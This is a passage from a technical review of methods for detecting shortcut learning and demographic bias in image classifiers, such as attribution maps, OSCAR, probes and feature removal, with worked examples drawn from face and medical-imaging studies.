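Some of these averages combine opposite effects for men and women. Long hair lowered men's ratings by 2.1 points and raised women's by 0.6, and multiple piercings also lowered men's ratings and slightly raised women's. The effects also depended heavily on the question. Across all the edits, the models chose "stylish" over "unstylish" 24 points more often than for the original faces, while the results for "honest" and "loyal" hardly changed. Clothes should affect whether somebody looks stylish, so that result isn't evidence of a shortcut. The 11-point shift towards "wealthy" is more worrying if anyone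 uses such a model to assess people.

About 15 of the 34 features that Kolli and colleagues tested account for nearly 80% of the total effect, so the subtitle's claim that a few cues drive most of the bias is a generous reading of the results. Nine of the features are clothing styles, and the test of these is flawed. The original pictures show the head and shoulders, but the clothing pictures show the whole body, so each clothing effect includes the effect of the new framing. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

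Comparing one outfit with another avoids the framing problem, because both pictures show the whole body. For young people, business clothes raised the ratings by 8.5 points and streetwear lowered them by 6.7, so the choice between these two styles changed the ratings by about 15 points.

The researchers checked 90% of the edited images by eye. They found that 98% showed the right person with only the intended change, and they regenerated the rest. Nano Banana did much worse in Nair and colleagues' test, where it made 15 to 17 unrequested changes per 100 hair instructions. Nair and colleagues applied four edits in a row, and their celebrity photographs were probably harder to edit than plain, front-facing portraits. But people checking thousands of faces may also miss a slight change in hair colour, so small effects, such as the half point for hair length or colour, deserve little weight.

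### Simulated bodies

An auditor can avoid unintended edits by building the scene in a computer simulation instead of asking a network to draw it. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) did this in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* to test software that names what a person in a video is doing. They combined three-dimensional bodies with recordings of real human movement and rendered each scene with seven skin textures. The movement, clothes, camera and lighting were identical in all seven versions, so the researchers didn't have to check whether these had changed.

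The full set of 8,400 short videos combines 20 actions, 10 movements per action, seven skin textures, two camera positions and three backgrounds. The backgrounds were strong cues. In an autumn park, the models tended to predict a few actions such as golf, whatever the person was doing. So the researchers kept only the background and camera position that worked best for each action, which left 200 movements in seven skin tones. They also dropped two of their five models because their accuracy on simulated videos was close to chance.

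For each pair of skin tones, they calculated how often the model's answer changed:

divergence rate = number of movements with different answers for the two skin tones / number of movements

*Example: if 30 of 200 movements get a different answer, the rate is 15%.*

All three remaining models changed some of their answers. In one case, a model recognised a cartwheel when the person had light skin but answered "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the person had dark skin. TC-CLIP, the most accurate of the three, changed its answers most often for every pair of skin tones.

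The researchers then tested whether some pairs of skin tones caused more changes than others. Several did, but nearly all of these differences were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Băltărețu and colleagues conclude that they have no clear evidence of bias against particular skin tones. Their test can't show that skin tone has no effect, because a model that changed its answer equally often for every pair would pass. The divergence rate also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't put either skin tone at a disadvantage.

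A model with low confidence in its label for an action may change its answer after almost any change to the picture. Researchers could test for this in the same simulation by changing the colour of the person's shirt. If that changed as many answers as changing the skin tone did, the models would be unstable in general, and skin tone would have no special role.

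## Comparing the image regions that models rely on

Editing photographs tests only the features that an auditor thinks of changing. An attribution map estimates how much each region of a picture contributed to a model's answer, so the auditor doesn't have to choose features in advance. The map usually appears as a coloured layer over the picture. If the map for a hair-colour classifier highlights the eyes and mouth, the classifier may be using signs of sex.

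### Two ways to make a map

Many image networks end in a layer with hundreds of channels. Each channel is a coarse grid with high values wherever a certain pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how fast the score for an answer such as "blond" would rise if a channel's values rose, and uses that rate as the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids:

map = Σ over channels k of (weight of channel k × grid of channel k)

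*Example: suppose one channel has the value 1 on hair, another has the value 1 on eyes, and both are 0 elsewhere. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.2, the map shows 0.6 on the hair and 0.2 on the eyes.*

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's final score and works backwards. It divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

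R_i = Σ over j of [z_ij / (sum of all contributions to j)] × R_j

*Example: a neuron with a share of 6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, so the inputs get 4 and 2.*

R_i is neuron i's share of the score, and z_ij is its contribution to neuron j in the next layer. The pixels' shares add up to the score. In the two-cue example, LRP would split the short-haired woman's score of −1.21 into −2.94 for her hair and +1.73 for her face.

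### Looking at maps one by one

A single map can expose a shortcut if the cue is odd enough. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses in a public photo collection. Some of the maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers named this behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

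But they also inspected maps for all 20 classes of a second model, a neural network, and missed a shortcut. The network needed square pictures, so software had padded the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers found this only with SpRAy, a method that sorts maps automatically:

1. Make an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
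3. Link each map to the ones most like it, and look for groups with few links between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links.
5. Have a person inspect the groups.

SpRAy sorted the horse classifier's maps into four groups. In one group the maps highlighted a horse and rider, in another they highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery, and in the last two they highlighted the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted the method to larger datasets by plotting the results in two dimensions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reran it on handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red, and got one group for colour and one for shape. The same study notes that individual maps can't establish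 that a model consistently avoids shortcuts.

With SpRAy, a person has to decide which groups of maps show shortcuts. This is easy when the maps highlight a tag or a red digit, but harder when they highlight the eyes, because the model could be using legitimate evidence from the eyes or relying on women's mascara.

### Whether maps reveal an unknown shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested maps on shortcuts they had planted. They took X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to other images and checked that its prediction switched to that class for more than 85% of them. They also trained normal networks, for which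 the figure was below 10%.

They then compared each network's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table shows the similarity scores for dog pictures with the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Attribution method | Network that used the tag | Network that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

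The maps highlighted the tag almost equally for both networks, so an auditor would have raised a false alarm about the normal one. Some of the similarity may come from large blank areas that all the maps share. The difference was clearer for hand X-rays, where networks that used the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 and normal ones scored 0.46 to 0.61. With background blur, the maps were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

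Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with attribution maps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. It fell to 2 only for people who were warned and saw results from TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts that the user names. The researchers conclude that maps are ineffective here. That is slightly harsh, since people with maps rated a normal classifier higher, at 4, but a median of 3 would not stop people from using a faulty model.

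*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a milder conclusion, that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compared explanations from models with and without the shortcut. An auditor with only one model can't make this comparison, so a highlighted tag or mouth is hard to interpret.

### OSCAR: comparing three models

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, adds the missing comparison. For a hair-colour classifier suspected of using signs of sex, it works as follows:

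1. Train a reference model to predict hair colour on images in which sex and hair colour are nearly unrelated.
2. Train another model to predict sex from the same images.
3. Make attribution maps for the audited model, the reference and the sex predictor on every test image.
4. Divide each map into blocks, average the values in each block, and rank the blocks from most to least important.
5. Take each block's median rank over all the test images, which gives one list of ranks per model.
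6. Measure how well the audited model's list agrees with the sex predictor's, beyond what the reference explains.

The last step uses a partial correlation. Achara and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts each list from the reference's list, and then correlate what is left over. This is equivalent to:

ρ = (r_AS − r_AR × r_SR) / √[(1 − r_AR²) × (1 − r_SR²)]

Here r is the ordinary correlation between two lists, and A, S and R are the audited model, the sex predictor and the reference. An invented example with six regions shows why the reference is needed.

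| Region | Reference | Sex predictor | Classifier with shortcut | Classifier without shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Eyes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mouth | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Clothes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Left background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Right background | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The ordinary correlation with the sex predictor is 0.94 for the classifier with the shortcut and 0.77 for the one without it. Both are high because every model gives little weight to clothes and background. Adjusting for the reference changes the correlations to 0.85 and −0.05.

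OSCAR also maps the blocks that contribute most to the score by multiplying the two leftovers for each block. These maps are easy to misread because a highlighted block can be one that both models rank lower than the reference does. In the example, the mouth accounts for 43% of the first classifier's score and the hair for 42%. The classifier and the sex predictor both rank the mouth higher than the reference does and the hair lower. In each case their leftovers have the same sign, so the product is positive.

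### What the scores mean

To test OSCAR, Achara and colleagues trained the audited CelebA models on 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men, and only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. They built similar imbalances into the training data for chest X-rays and brain scans. The ranges in the table cover several ways of dividing the images into blocks.

| Task, with sex as the attribute | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
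|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in CelebA | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Pleural effusion in chest X-rays | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease in brain scans | 0.89 | not tested |

All the scores are high, as expected given how strongly training rewarded using sex as a cue. But a higher score doesn't always mean a model fails worse. On CelebA, InceptionV3 had a lower score than ResNet-50 but also a lower worst-group accuracy (17.2% compared with 20.8%).

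The researchers then raised the number of conflicting cases from 25 to 2,000 per group, so that together they made up 40% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, but sex remained about as easy to read from the networks' internal features. The score moved towards zero for chest X-rays and went from strongly positive to negative for CelebA.

Achara and colleagues suggest that signs of sex are concentrated in a few parts of a face but spread across an X-ray, for example as shadows from breast tissue. If so, a face model that no longer needs those parts would shift away from them in a consistent pattern. The negative scores may instead reflect very small differences, because a correlation measures whether two sets of leftover values vary together, regardless of their size. As the training data become more like the reference model's, the two models should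 rank regions more similarly, but a trivial difference between them could still produce a large positive or negative score.

The scores were stable when the researchers retrained the models with other random seeds, and a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, gave similar results. The attribution method mattered for some networks. Scores were steadier with LRP for VGG16 and with Grad-CAM for MobileNetV3.

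The statistical test is less reliable. It shuffles the blocks 10,000 times to estimate how often chance would produce such a strong correlation. But for images of this size, the final layer of a ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 positions, so neighbouring blocks in a fine grid share most of their information. Shuffling them as if they were independent makes the result look more significant than it is. Achara and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals by resampling the images, which avoids this particular problem.

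### Patterns in subsets of images

OSCAR produces one map for a whole dataset, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only some images. In August 2026, Achara and colleagues published an extension that keeps two partial correlations for each image, a shortcut score and a task score. The shortcut score is calculated as before. The task score measures how well the audited model agrees with the reference, controlling for the sex predictor. The method then finds eight patterns whose weighted sums approximate each image's block-by-block contributions.

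In this study, 10% of the CelebA training images were conflicting cases. On a test set with equal numbers from each label-attribute group, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.28 for the biased ResNet-50 and 0.05 for its reference.

The ten CelebA images most typical of one pattern had an error rate of 90%, compared with about 13% for the whole test set. Achara and colleagues showed the two patterns with the highest error rates out of eight, but even with that selection, chance would almost never produce nine errors in ten. Nine of the ten people were men and eight were blond. The pattern therefore mostly corresponded to blond men, the group that an auditor with labels for sex and hair colour would check first.

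The patterns can also help an auditor decide which images to inspect. The researchers measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to predict which of the other images the model would get wrong. For CelebA, the fifth of images predicted to be riskiest contained 59% of the ResNet's errors and 64% of the vision transformer's. Choosing the images with the lowest task scores worked slightly better, at 64% and 65%, and beat the patterns in nine of ten combinations of dataset and network. The patterns are therefore more useful for showing where models differ than for finding mistakes.

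An even simpler check, which needs no maps, would be to list the images on which the audited model and the reference give different answers. The study doesn't compare its method with this check.

### Hiding and suppressing regions

A map is only an estimate, so the researchers tested whether the highlighted regions affected the models' answers. They covered an eighth of each image, choosing regions that contributed to the shortcut score, regions that contributed to the task score, or random ones. The table shows the change in the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

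| Model | Gap before | Shortcut regions hidden | Task regions hidden | Random regions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 27.6 | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
| CelebA, vision transformer | 23.7 | +4.4 | +50.7 | +8.8 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| Chest X-rays, vision transformer | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 24.2 | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
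| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 41.6 | +0.9 | +40.3 | +12.3 |

Hiding the shortcut regions hardly changed the gap for the CelebA models, and overall accuracy fell by less than one point. The gap should have narrowed if the models judged hair colour by those regions. Signs of sex may be spread over so much of the face that plenty remain when an eighth of the image is covered. Some of the hidden blocks may also have been ones that neither model relied on much. For chest X-rays, hiding the shortcut regions did narrow the gap, but with the ResNet, hiding random regions narrowed it just as much.

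Hiding the task regions, which on CelebA were mostly hair, had a much larger effect. A plausible explanation is that the model relies on the person's sex when the hair is hidden. The gap would also widen if the model predicted "not blond" more often overall, and the results don't separate these explanations. Covering patches also makes an image unlike anything in the training data.

Researchers can change a network's internal features instead of covering parts of the image. In the original OSCAR study, Achara and colleagues weakened the features in shortcut regions and strengthened those in task regions. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for ResNet-50 and from 17.2% to 38.0% for InceptionV3. When they scrambled the map of these regions, ResNet-50 averaged only 21.1%, which is good evidence that the location of the changes mattered. On chest X-rays, one network improved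 by about four points and the other got slightly worse.

The 2026 extension used a similar intervention, with a smaller effect. It narrowed the CelebA gap by 7.7 points for ResNet-50 and 4.0 for the vision transformer. Repeating the intervention five times increased the reductions to 11.3 and 9.8 points, but widened the ResNet's gap on chest X-rays by 6.2 points. The best CelebA result still left a gap of at least about 14 points, while the reference models had gaps of 5 to 7. A developer who has trained a good reference model may do better to use it instead of the audited one.

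Masking can also be part of training. In *Fair Facial Attribute Recognition via Group-Decoupled Vision Transformer with Mask-Guided Correlation Suppression* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues trained one network to find regions that predict sex but not the target attribute, then trained a second with those regions masked. For hair colour in CelebA, their measure of unequal error rates between the sexes was 0.117, compared with 0.259 for an earlier masking method. Their model also processes each label-attribute group differently, so masking alone may not explain the improvement.

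### Measuring overlap without a reference

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, proposed a method that doesn't require a balanced reference. They trained a network to predict all 40 CelebA attributes, including sex, and measured how much the map for each attribute overlapped with the map for sex. They first scaled each map so that its values added up to 1:

overlap = Σ (M₁ × M₂) / Σ [(M₁ + M₂) / 2]², summed over all positions

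*Example: if one map is split evenly between two blocks and the other lies entirely on the first block, the overlap is 0.5 / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.8.*

Identical maps score 1, and maps with no common region score 0. The same formula can compare a map with the outline of an object, as in a test on Waterbirds. As the share of birds on matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, the overlap between the maps and the birds fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. In relative terms, overlap fell by 42% and accuracy by 74%, although Serianni and colleagues describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional.

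In CelebA, the image regions used to predict lipstick overlapped most with those used to predict sex, at 0.94. The network used the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth to predict lipstick, which suggests that it partly relied on a person's apparent sex. For moustaches, the overlap was 0.94 in pictures of people not labelled male and 0.82 to 0.84 in pictures of men. A network can usually rule out a moustache by recognising a woman, but it needs more detail from the face when the person is a man.

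The regions used to predict glasses also overlapped strongly with those used to predict sex, at 0.86, although the two labels are only weakly correlated. To find out why, the researchers trained separate sex classifiers on people with and without glasses. The maps highlighted the eyes for people without glasses and the mouth for people with them. The original network had apparently used different features around the eyes for each prediction, so overlapping regions do not prove that a model relies on the same features.

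Blond hair is harder to interpret. When Serianni and colleagues weakened its correlation with sex in the training data, the image regions that models used to predict blond hair and sex overlapped about as much as before, whereas the overlap for wavy hair fell. They infer that some unlabelled feature links blond hair to sex, and predict that rebalancing the data might not help much. Earlier results count against this prediction, since group DRO and last-layer retraining both raised accuracy on blond men above 86%. The overlap may instead come from something harmless, such as hair lying close to the face.

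### What an auditor needs beforehand

Like group DRO, OSCAR and its extension require a label for the suspected attribute. To test whether a sex classifier relies on hair length, an auditor would also have to train two other networks, a reference model trained on enough short-haired women and long-haired men and a model that predicts hair length. Achara and colleagues suggest first using slice discovery to find candidate attributes.

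Balanced data may also be scarce. CelebA had only 1,374 blond men for training the reference, and the brain-scan collection was too small to train a fully balanced reference. If the reference still uses the shortcut, controlling for the reference removes part of what the auditor is trying to detect. The sex predictor can also be weak. It classified 98% of the faces correctly but only 79% of the brain scans, so its maps for the scans are a poorer guide to where signs of sex appear.

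An auditor with labels and a balanced test set can already reveal the failure directly by comparing blond men with blond women. The maps add an estimate of where the cue is. That estimate is most useful for medical images, where people can't see the signs of sex that a network uses.

A block's location is meaningful only if that block shows the same thing in every picture. Cropped faces and chest X-rays roughly meet this condition, and the researchers used software to align the brain scans. Photographs of whole scenes don't meet it. The Waterbirds results show that some variation is tolerable, since birds covered 13.4% of the average test image but contained 57.5% of the strongest task regions and only 7.9% of the strongest shortcut regions.

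Even when a map locates a cue correctly, it does not show whether the model relies on the cue's colour, shape or texture. To find out whether a sex classifier uses the shape of the lips or the lipstick on them, an auditor could change the colour of the lips in the photograph while keeping their shape.

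## Telling what a model encodes from what it uses

Auditors can edit something visible, such as lip colour, but X-rays are harder to edit in this way because radiologists generally can't see the signs of a patient's sex, age or race that networks find in them. Researchers therefore study the network's internal features. A model encodes an attribute if someone can work it out from those features, and relies on the attribute if its answers depend on it. Much of the dispute over medical models is about whether evidence of encoding is also evidence of reliance.

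### Race in medical scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

*Example: two Black patients score 0.9 and 0.4 for "Black", and two white patients score 0.5 and 0.2. The Black patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.*

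The table shows the AUC for identifying Black patients.

| Scan | Same source as the training data | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 | not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | not tested |

The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation of how the networks predicted race and didn't find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. The networks did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, and did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. The networks could usually predict race from a ninth of the image.

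Heart ultrasound gives a different result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, but they predicted race less well, and the results didn't carry over to other hospitals. The networks seemed to predict race from known differences between the patient groups.

Gichoya and colleagues also argued that models recognise race and "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments don't show this. They combined their finding with earlier reports that diagnostic models perform differently across racial groups, and acknowledge that they established no new disparities. But a model could recognise race and do worse on one group for an unrelated reason.

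### What a probe can show

A more direct approach is to look for race inside a model that was trained only to detect disease. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features:

1. Train a network to detect a disease, then freeze it.
2. Run images through it and record the features in its second-to-last layer.
3. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict race from those features.
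4. Measure the classifier's AUC on new images.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a successful probe doesn't show that the disease model uses race. The probe learns its own weights for the features, and these can differ completely from the disease model's.

| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Disease score (sum) | Probe's score (difference) |
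|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, group A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sick, group B | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Healthy, group A | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Healthy, group B | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose a disease model adds two features, and a probe trained to predict demographic group subtracts the second from the first. The probe could identify everyone's group correctly even if the disease score is the same for both groups. Glocker and colleagues compare a probe to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

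The researchers also checked whether the reported racial gaps came from the models or from the mix of patients in the test data. On two public chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, they set a single threshold that gave a 20% false positive rate overall. For the label "no finding", a false positive is a patient with a finding whom the model calls healthy. On CheXpert, this happened to 23% of Black patients with a finding. When the researchers resampled the test images to even out race, age and how common each disease was, the figure fell to 20%. On MIMIC-CXR, it fell from 25% to 21%. A gap remained for fluid around the lungs, which the CheXpert model found in 72% of Black patients who had it and 78% of white patients who had it after resampling.

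Resampling doesn't entirely rule out shortcut learning. Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the others, so a model that used age as a shortcut could produce a racial gap. Resampling to balance the ages would remove that gap but leave the shortcut in place.

Later studies found further cases of models encoding demographic information. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* examined a foundation model, a large network that developers train once and adapt to many tasks. Its features differed more by sex and race than those of an ordinary disease model. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found demographic information in models for chest X-rays and for photographs of eyes and skin, and argues that such encoding leads to performance gaps between groups.

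Achara and colleagues trained models to evaluate OSCAR, their method for comparing attribution maps, and these models are also a good test of that argument. They used training data that were either heavily biased, with almost no conflicting cases, or roughly balanced. The table shows how well a probe could predict sex from each model.

| Model | AUC after biased training | AUC after balanced training |
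|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, ResNet-50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| CelebA faces, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans, ResNet-50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

The two CelebA ResNets encoded sex almost equally well, but the biased one classified only 20.8% of its worst group correctly, and the balanced one did far better. An auditor who had only the probe results couldn't tell which model was biased. The InceptionV3 models for chest X-rays are a partial exception because the biased one encoded sex more strongly, but balanced training still left plenty of information about sex in the features (AUC 0.758).

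### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

If a model relies on an attribute, making it encode the attribute more or less strongly should change how fairly it treats people. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, turned this idea into a test called ShorT:

1. Give the network two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, which share the same internal features.
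2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen number. A positive number makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less.
3. Train 125 models, using 25 different numbers and five random seeds for each.
4. Probe each model for age, and measure how much its error rates change with age.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across the models.

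The measure of unfairness is called separation:

separation = (|b₁| + |b₀|) / 2

*Example: with a separation of 0.02, the odds that the model flags a patient change by a factor of about e^(0.02 × 10) = 1.22 over ten years of age.*

Here b₁ is the change in the log-odds of a positive answer per year of age among patients with the disease, and b₀ is the same change among patients without it. A score of zero means error rates don't steadily rise or fall with age.

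Brown and colleagues first tested models that detect pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs. They also made a biased version of the data, by dropping mainly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and a balanced version in which ages were similar. A positive correlation in the table means that models that encoded the attribute more strongly were less fair.

| Task | Attribute | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
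|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | Age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | not applicable | 0.47 | below 0.001 |

As expected, the effusion results showed a strong correlation when the researchers strengthened the link between age and disease, and none when they removed it. They also show that encoding alone reveals little about whether a model uses age. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, those trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016 (1.6% per decade), compared with 0.0384 (47% per decade) for those trained on biased data.

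For acne, the models encoded age and were much less likely to recognise the condition in older patients, but Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut wasn't the main cause. Acne may look different in older people, or the labels may be worse. This conclusion is shakier than the one for effusion because the acne correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data. Each figure comes from roughly a hundred models, so chance could easily explain the difference.

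ShorT indicates whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure the size of its effect. Reducing the encoding of age may also damage other features, which could change the error rates for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Because the auditor has to train many versions of the model, ShorT is of little use to anyone outside the company that built the model.

### Removing an attribute from the features

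It takes less computation to leave the network unchanged and delete the attribute from its features. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 patient characteristics, using six foundation models and 230,697 chest X-rays. They removed the part of the features that a linear model could predict from the characteristic, retrained a simple disease classifier on the rest, and measured the loss in AUC, averaged over ten findings.

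| Characteristic | AUC of a probe | Loss after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race, Black or white | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex better than any other characteristic but used it least. The loss depended much more on how strongly a characteristic was associated with the findings in the patients' records than on how well the models encoded it. The strength of that association explained about half of the variation in the loss.

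Removing race didn't make the classifiers fairer either. The average difference in AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after, though part of that difference may be noise because some of the groups are small. A small neural network could still predict race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91, so the removal was incomplete and the result rules out only a linear use of race.

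The heart-failure result is also hard to interpret. Heart failure enlarges the heart and can cause fluid to build up around the lungs, so removing signs of heart failure removes signs of the findings themselves. The loss of 0.018 therefore doesn't show that the models relied on a shortcut.

### Shortcut or shared biology

Age poses the same problem in detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Glaucoma becomes more common as people get older, and both ageing and glaucoma change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If removing age from a model's features makes it worse at detecting glaucoma, the model may have treated older eyes as more likely to be diseased, or glaucoma may make an eye look older, in which case the removal deleted evidence of the disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) calls the first case a shortcut and the second an overlap, and proposes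 a test to tell them apart.

The test relies on the fact that a shortcut works only while age predicts the disease. Among sick and healthy people of the same age, knowing somebody's age is no help, so removing it should cost nothing. If the disease itself makes eyes look older, removing age should still do harm. The steps are:

1. Train a simple disease classifier on a frozen model's features and measure its AUC.
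2. Find the age direction by subtracting the average features of patients under 60 from those of patients aged 60 or over. Find the sex direction in the same way.
3. Remove both directions from everyone's features, retrain the classifier, and record the change in AUC.
4. Pair each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Repeat the first three steps on these pairs alone.
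5. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the patients, and remove the meaningless directions that result. Do this 20 times and average the change in AUC.
6. Subtract that average from the change in step 4, and repeat the whole comparison with 20 different random pairings.

Removing a direction d of length one from features x uses this formula:

new x = x − (x · d) × d

*Example: in the four-patient table, the direction for group is (1, −1) / √2. Removing it turns the first patient's features from (2, 0) into (1, 1). They still add up to 2, so the disease score is unchanged.*

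The last step gives the excess:

excess = change after removing the real attributes − average change after removing shuffled ones

*Example: for one chest X-ray model, removing age and sex changed the AUC by −0.0232 on matched patients. Removing shuffled attributes changed it by −0.0236, so the excess is +0.0004.*

Without the shuffling, an auditor would have mistakenly attributed that loss of 0.0232 to shared biology. Removing any two directions from those features caused about as large a loss.

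### A worked case with 79 pairs

PAPILA is a collection of eye photographs with 87 glaucomatous and 333 healthy eyes. The healthy people are younger, so age strongly predicts glaucoma. Sharma tested three foundation models on PAPILA. The second column gives the share of the variation in age that a linear model could predict from each model's features.

| Model | Age predictable from features | Change in AUC, all eyes | Change in AUC, matched pairs | Excess |
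|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 65% | −0.057 | +0.010 | +0.017 |
| DINOv2 | 34% | −0.090 | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Dual-IFM | 48% | −0.032 | +0.012 | +0.010 |

DINOv2 encoded age the least but lost the most performance when Sharma removed age and sex. On pairs of similar age, the loss almost vanished. Removing the real attributes hurt performance more than removing shuffled ones in only 8 of 20 pairings. The classifiers could still detect glaucoma in these pairs, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.80, so they weren't using age alone.

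The remaining loss was undetectable, but there may still be a small one. There were only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well. At an earlier layer of DINOv2, the 95% confidence interval for the change on matched pairs ran from −0.033 to +0.029, so a loss of 0.02 or 0.03 could go unnoticed. A separate check also gives weaker support for DINOv2, the model with the largest loss. When Sharma divided the patients into three age bands, 0.034 of DINOv2's 0.090 loss arose within the bands, compared with 0.006 of 0.057 for RETFound.

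The larger datasets show why matching on every removed attribute matters. For enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, matching on age alone left a small excess loss of 0.002 to 0.008 in all three models tested. This excess disappeared when Sharma matched 1,494 pairs on both age and sex. An auditor who matched only on age could have mistaken the models' use of sex for biology.

### Checks with known answers

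Sharma also ran the test on cases where the right answer was known. In one, Sharma widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years by choosing younger healthy patients from another eye collection. For RETFound, the loss on all patients nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058, while the excess loss on matched patients barely changed, from 0.006 to 0.005. The deliberately added correlation therefore had little effect on the test's result.

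In another check, Sharma planted an overlap by shifting sick patients' features along the age direction. A shift of half a standard deviation produced an excess loss of 0.007 for the eye photographs and 0.024 for chest X-rays. On all the eye photographs, the same shift raised the total loss to 0.125. The excess losses are small for such a large effect, which Sharma attributes to the retrained classifier recovering much of the deleted evidence from other features.

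When Sharma planted a pure age shortcut, the test falsely detected an overlap in three of six attempts with DINOv2 and in none of six with RETFound. These false alarms produced an excess of up to 0.005, so Sharma treats any smaller excess as undetectable. The excess did not go above that limit in any of the nine combinations of model and task that were matched on both age and sex, and Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains each loss.

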